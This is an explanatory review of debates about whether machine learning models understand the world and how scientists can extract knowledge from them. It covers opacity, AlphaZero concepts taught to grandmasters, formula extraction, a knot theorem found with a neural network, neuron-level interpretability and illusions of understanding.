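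Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, found that much smaller models, with about 9,000 parameters, needed some general physical structure built in. The models learned the rest from data. In simulations such as shallow water, they correctly predicted outcomes for values of gravity and other quantities that were not in their training data. Models of the same size without the built-in structure did no better than chance. Wan's success suggests that such structure isn't always necessary, perhaps because large video models have already learned a good deal about motion from other videos.

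A stricter test would put the model under new conditions and also examine its internal workings. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, propose ways to check whether a network uses a law throughout the range in which the law holds. Researchers may not know in advance which physical quantity to look for, so *MultiEcho* (2026) describes a method that first records everything about how a trained model responds to changed conditions, and only then looks for a physical quantity to explain the responses.

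### From many numbers to a few

David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks prediction and understanding need different kinds of description. *Unifying complexity science and machine learning* (Krakauer, 2023) describes machine learning as fine-grained prediction, which uses a huge number of parameters to capture detail. Complexity science aims at coarse-grained understanding, which leaves out most of the detail and relates a few summary quantities to one another. In Simon's building, for example, one temperature per room is a coarse-grained description of the cubicles.

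In physics, a short theory can often both predict and explain. Krakauer argues that this is rare in biology and economics, because living things and societies depend on long histories of accidents. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who compared physics to working out the rules of chess by watching a game. Someone who knew every rule might still not understand why a player made a particular move.

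Ockham's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the facts. For complex systems, Krakauer thinks we should look for simplicity in the process that produces a model, not in the model itself. He calls this Meta-Ockham. Natural selection is simple but has produced very long genomes, and a simple training procedure can produce a network with billions of parameters.

Krakauer proposes joining prediction and understanding by first training a large model, then searching it for a few quantities that summarise what it has learned. Scientists could build an ordinary theory from these quantities. He compares the model to a telescope, which collects the light astronomers need for a theory of orbits. He suggests that in some fields nobody will be able to find the theory until someone has trained a very large model.

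In 2020, Miles Cranmer and colleagues trained a neural network on the behaviour of dark matter, the invisible material that makes up most of the matter in the universe, and then searched for short formulas that matched what it had learned. But they had built part of the answer into the network by designing it around interactions between particles.

Krakauer's proposal also depends on the model containing a few summary quantities to find, which a simple training process does not guarantee. Vafa and colleagues used a simple process on data that followed a very short law, but their search for a formula produced nonsense. If Freeborn is right that networks usually learn a patchwork, such searches could often fail.

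### A dispute about facts or about a word

People who disagree about whether AI systems understand often agree about what the systems can do. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that many of these disputes are mainly about what understanding requires. Some people judge by behaviour alone, while others also require the right kind of process inside the system, or a connection to the world through the senses and action.

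For example, everyone can accept that the network Vafa and colleagues trained predicts orbits extremely well and learns forces badly. People will still disagree about whether it understands orbits if some think understanding is reliable prediction in unfamiliar solar systems and others think it requires knowing why planets move as they do. More experiments on the network would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what "understand" means.

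Other parts of the dispute are factual. Duede and Freeborn differ partly over how much evidence there is that a network's internal states correspond to things in the world, and experiments can add to that evidence. Whether the gas-flow network contains a usable description of the physics is also factual, though no one can answer it from a bell curve.

Saying that a model "understands" something can still mislead people about what it can do. A person who can predict orbits from Newton's laws can also calculate forces, and a person who understands addition can usually add larger numbers. A neural network can have one of these abilities without the other. Nguyen notes that AI systems able to solve research-level mathematics problems have also ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Someone who hears that a model "understands" the weather may therefore wrongly expect it to forecast a record heatwave accurately.

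## Can people learn what a model has learned?

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every weight and repeat every calculation, and still have no idea why it predicts rain. People can use such a model without understanding it, as hurricane forecasters do, but they would gain much more if they could find out what it has learned and apply that themselves.

### What opacity is

Philosophers call such a process opaque. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process opaque to a person at a particular time if they do not know everything about it that matters for judging its results. It is essentially opaque if they could never know all of this, given what kind of being they are.

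A process can therefore stop being opaque. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was opaque to nearly everyone when it appeared, but number theorists are working through it. A trillion-step calculation in which every step matters is essentially opaque to any human, because going through it at one step a second would take more than 30,000 years.

Like Brodie's argument, this definition of essential opacity attributes opacity to people's limitations. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning has other causes. If so, a much larger mind might find some models just as opaque. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers Humphreys's definition too narrow. Someone can know every step of a process without understanding it, as readers of very long proofs find.

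The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguished three things a person might know about a program: the general rules it follows, how its code carries out those rules, and what happened when it ran on a particular machine. Scientists who write a conventional weather model know its rules because they chose them. Duede explains that nobody can state the rules a neural network follows or say how its weights carry them out.

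### Weak evidence or a closed box

The philosopher Emily Sullivan doubts that opacity is the main obstacle to learning about the world with these models. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* starts with a much simpler model by the economist Thomas Schelling. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, even though the rule allowed coins to stay where they were in a minority.

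Schelling's model shows how a city could become segregated without racist institutions. To explain why a real city is segregated, researchers also need evidence that people there move for the reason the model assumes, and they had none until many years later. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty. Knowing which programming language the model was written in would not reduce this uncertainty.

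Sullivan compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

Another network predicted illnesses from patients' medical records. It did well on schizophrenia but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its designers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test does little to distinguish one patient from another. Some of what the network learned may therefore be about doctors' decisions rather than disease.

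The third network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it picked out the gay man 91% of the time. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence orientation. But the network also used grooming and pose, which have nothing to do with those hormones. People can learn a lot from the first network but very little from the third about the causes of sexual orientation. Sullivan therefore concludes that how much people can learn from a network depends on the evidence rather than on how opaque the network is.

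The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that the comparison shows only that evidence matters, and that opacity could matter too. They also think some of what Sullivan counts as understanding is rather limited. If a network can predict schizophrenia from medical records, we learn that such predictions are possible, but hardly anything about schizophrenia.

Their main objection is that the two problems overlap. A network may be accurate because it relies on an accidental clue, and finding that clue requires finding out how the network works. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) gave an example. In hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, but only because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. The researchers noticed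 the problem because the pattern appeared as a readable rule in one of their models. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate, but they decided not to use it because it might have learned the same pattern and others like it.

This example favours Räz and Beisbart, at least where mistakes are dangerous. Sullivan has since accepted, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, that a model needs to be more transparent when errors would do more harm. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with Schelling's coins and treats learned models as phenomenological models. Such models describe a regularity without explaining what produces it, as Kepler's ellipse did for planetary orbits.

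### An instrument, a source of ideas or a teacher

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them understand something new. They used de Regt's standard, which requires a rough grasp of a theory's consequences. By this standard, a perfect battery material found by a computer would not count as understanding unless chemists could use the idea behind it elsewhere.

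They describe three roles for a computer. One is as a kind of microscope that shows people things no experiment can yet reach. For example, simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein showed that the sugars attached to it do more than shield it from the immune system.

People can also get ideas from a computer. Chemists who simulated ammonia under high pressure expected closely packed ammonia molecules, but the most stable arrangement had alternating layers of molecules with one hydrogen too few and molecules with one too many. They recognised this as a familiar acid-base reaction, and they can now look for it in other materials without running a simulation.

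In the remaining role, the computer itself understands something new and explains it. Krenn and colleagues found no example of this in 2022, but they proposed a test in which a machine teaches a theory to a student and a referee then questions each of them separately. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the machine has understood the theory. AI systems' help in explaining the Riemann proof comes closer to this role than anything Krenn and colleagues found.

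The test makes the large assumption that a machine can explain to a human expert whatever it understands, even if the subject is far beyond what experts know now. A failed lesson might mean that the machine didn't understand the theory, or that the expert was unable to learn it.

### Chess lessons for four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

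AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so each position has a line of play it chooses and others it rejects. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, at each step along these lines. They then looked for a set of weights that gave the chosen line a higher score than the rejected ones at every step, using as few of the numbers as possible. Suppose the activity at one step is 2, 5 and 1 on the chosen line and 2, 3 and 4 on a rejected one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 give scores of 5 and 3, so they separate the two lines using only the middle number. The researchers treated each set of weights as a possible concept.

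Many of these candidates were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and checked whether it improved on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters and removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates because patterns in the human games explained them too well. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates would remain after both stages.

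Four grandmasters, all with world championship titles, then worked on puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They first tried some without help, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
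| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance slightly exposed Black's king. White could therefore later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would have lost if the pawn had not moved.

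The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. They may have learned the concepts or just learned to consider stranger moves. Schut and colleagues accept that the second explanation is possible, though they think such experienced players already look for unusual ideas. The researchers could rule out a similar explanation for the weaker version of AlphaZero, because it improved less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster studied random positions for comparison.

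It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle but admit it isn't clear what its examples have in common, so Krenn's referee would have little to ask about. Still, a player can use a pattern without being able to name it, as chess masters do with most of their thousands of chunks.

### From a network to a formula

People can learn a formula from a model more easily than a feeling for chess positions. Pablo Lemos and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 30 years of observations of the Sun, planets and moons, then used a program to search for a short formula that matched the forces the network had learned. Krenn and colleagues report that the program found Newton's law of gravitation and that the network also correctly inferred the masses of the bodies.

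Vafa and colleagues ran the same kind of search and got nonsense. The main difference is that Lemos's team had built a good deal of physics into the network, including Newton's laws of motion, so it had to learn only the bodies' masses and the force between each pair. Krenn and colleagues warn that people who already know a law may steer the program towards it without noticing, for instance by choosing convenient coordinates.

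Cranmer and colleagues found a new formula that estimates how dense a clump of dark matter is from the masses of the clumps around it. On clumps unlike those in the training data, the formula was more accurate than the network they extracted it from. So extracting a formula can sometimes improve predictions as well as make them easier to understand, perhaps because a short formula can't include accidental details of the training data. But the method can work only if a reasonably short formula exists.

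### Three numbers about a knot

Mathematicians can sometimes learn from a neural network without working out how it makes its predictions. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop of string. Mathematicians tell knots apart by calculating quantities that stay the same however the string moves, as long as it isn't cut. One, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others, such as volume, describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Nobody knew of a close connection between the signature and these geometric quantities.

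Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind and several universities (2021) trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric quantities. The network did far better than chance, so the signature and those quantities had to be connected. They then measured how much the prediction changed when they changed each input slightly. Three inputs mattered much more than the rest, and a new network given only those three did about as well.

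With only three numbers to think about, the mathematicians found a way to combine them into a single quantity, which they called the slope. It is roughly twice the signature. They guessed that the difference between the two could never be much larger than the knot's volume, and large sets of examples agreed. But when they tried to prove it, they found knots for which it was false. They went on to prove a corrected version:

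|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ r³

Here c is a fixed number, and r measures how far you can go from any point in the space around the knot before the space wraps around on itself. When r is very small, the difference can be large.

The network supplied a clue, which people turned into a conjecture and then proved. They could understand the theorem without understanding the network's weights, which supports Sullivan's view that a model's opacity need not prevent people from learning with it. The proof also showed that the pattern was real. It helped that people had already named all the inputs and that only three of them mattered. Fifteen interacting quantities would have been much harder to turn into a conjecture.

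### Neurons with one job

If the useful information is inside the network rather than in its inputs, researchers have to look at the network's units, or neurons. Two pieces of work challenged the long-standing view that most neurons mix unrelated concepts, so that one might respond to both cats and cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that individual neurons are mostly understandable, and estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

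If this is right, Duede's argument that no unit has a meaning of its own is too pessimistic, at least for language models, and Brodie's claim that learned models lack human concepts is weaker. But language models learn from human writing, so we would expect them to contain some concepts that people have words for. A network trained on proteins or the weather might have neurons that each do one job that nobody has a name for. Even a complete list of what each neuron does would leave much of a model's behaviour unexplained, because that behaviour depends on how thousands of neurons work together.

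Some of what a network learns may also be spread over several neurons in an orderly way. *The world inside neural networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, collects many examples. Language models arrange the days of the week in a loop, so that Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. A loop takes at least two numbers to describe, so someone examining one neuron at a time could easily miss it.

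Goodfire also used this approach on a model trained on epigenomic data, which describe chemical marks on DNA that affect how active genes are. It reports finding a curve in the model that corresponded to a previously unknown class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) for Alzheimer's. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues knew of no case in which AI had revealed a pattern in scientific data that people had overlooked and that led to new understanding. The Alzheimer's result is a pattern people had overlooked, but whether it leads to new understanding depends on how the biomarkers are related to the disease. They could reflect part of its cause, one of its effects, or something that just happens to be more common in patients, like the routine tests in the medical records. Looking further into the model can suggest which, but finding out for certain requires studies of patients.

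### What gets left behind

All of these successes involve things that people could learn, and the methods partly guaranteed that. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a weaker player could pick up from examples, and a search for short formulas finds only short formulas. If a model also contains knowledge that no person could absorb, these methods will miss it, and we can't tell from a growing list of successes how much of that knowledge there is.

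In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in the network, although it had learned chess through self-play. But they were looking for concepts that people already had, so they could not tell what else the network had learned.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found signs of a gap in a different network, one that plays at grandmaster level. They tried to identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the network's internal activity. Their accuracy was up to 85% in the early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers, closer to the choice of a move. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if half the positions contained the concept.

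The experiment shows that human concepts become harder to find in the model's deeper layers, but it does not show what replaces them. Lomasov and colleagues interpret the result as a drift towards alien representations. A more ordinary explanation is that the deeper layers no longer carry the information because the model has already used it, just as a player who has decided to attack the king may stop thinking about who controls the centre.

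To measure the gap, it is better to test how well people or simpler models do with only the part they have learned than to count the candidates that Schut and colleagues eliminated. They eliminated 97.6%, but many of those applied to only one position, or the weaker version of AlphaZero had already learned them. In the knot problem, three numbers predicted the signature about as well as the full list, so almost nothing was lost. The grandmasters still missed 27 of the 51 final puzzles. More lessons might have helped them, but nobody knows how much.

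### Feeling that one understands

People can also overestimate how much they have learned from a model. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe three illusions. Scientists may think they understand something more deeply than they do. They may think they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those AI tools can test. They may also think an AI tool has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and the choices of the people who made it.

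Their warning rests mostly on what psychologists know about people in general, and the strength of the evidence varies. The illusion of depth has the best support. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) told people about invented natural phenomena, such as rocks that glow. People rated their understanding higher if they read that scientists had explained the phenomenon, even though they hadn't seen the explanation. The effect disappeared when they were told the explanation was a military secret. So people seem to confuse what they know with what they could find out, and it would be easy to do the same with a helpful AI system. But the participants were members of the public, and scientists might be more careful about their own field.

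Explanations of a model can similarly make people think they understand it when they don't. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested several methods of highlighting the pixels a network relied on. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which left it unable to recognise anything, so the highlights should have changed completely. With some methods, the highlights hardly changed and still traced the outline of the object convincingly.

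There is less evidence for the illusion about hypotheses. The scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed reported a shift towards safer questions, but they may have known what they were leaving out. The skin cancer network illustrates the illusion that AI tools have no viewpoint, because it was trained mostly on photographs of white skin and is unreliable on other skin.

Asking people whether they understand what a model has learned is a poor test of whether they do. Krenn and colleagues relied partly on scientists' own accounts of what they had learned, while Schut and colleagues tested chess grandmasters on new puzzles. Mathematicians have the strictest test, which is proof. Davies and colleagues had a simple conjecture about knots that fit large sets of examples, and they found out it was wrong only because they tried to prove it.
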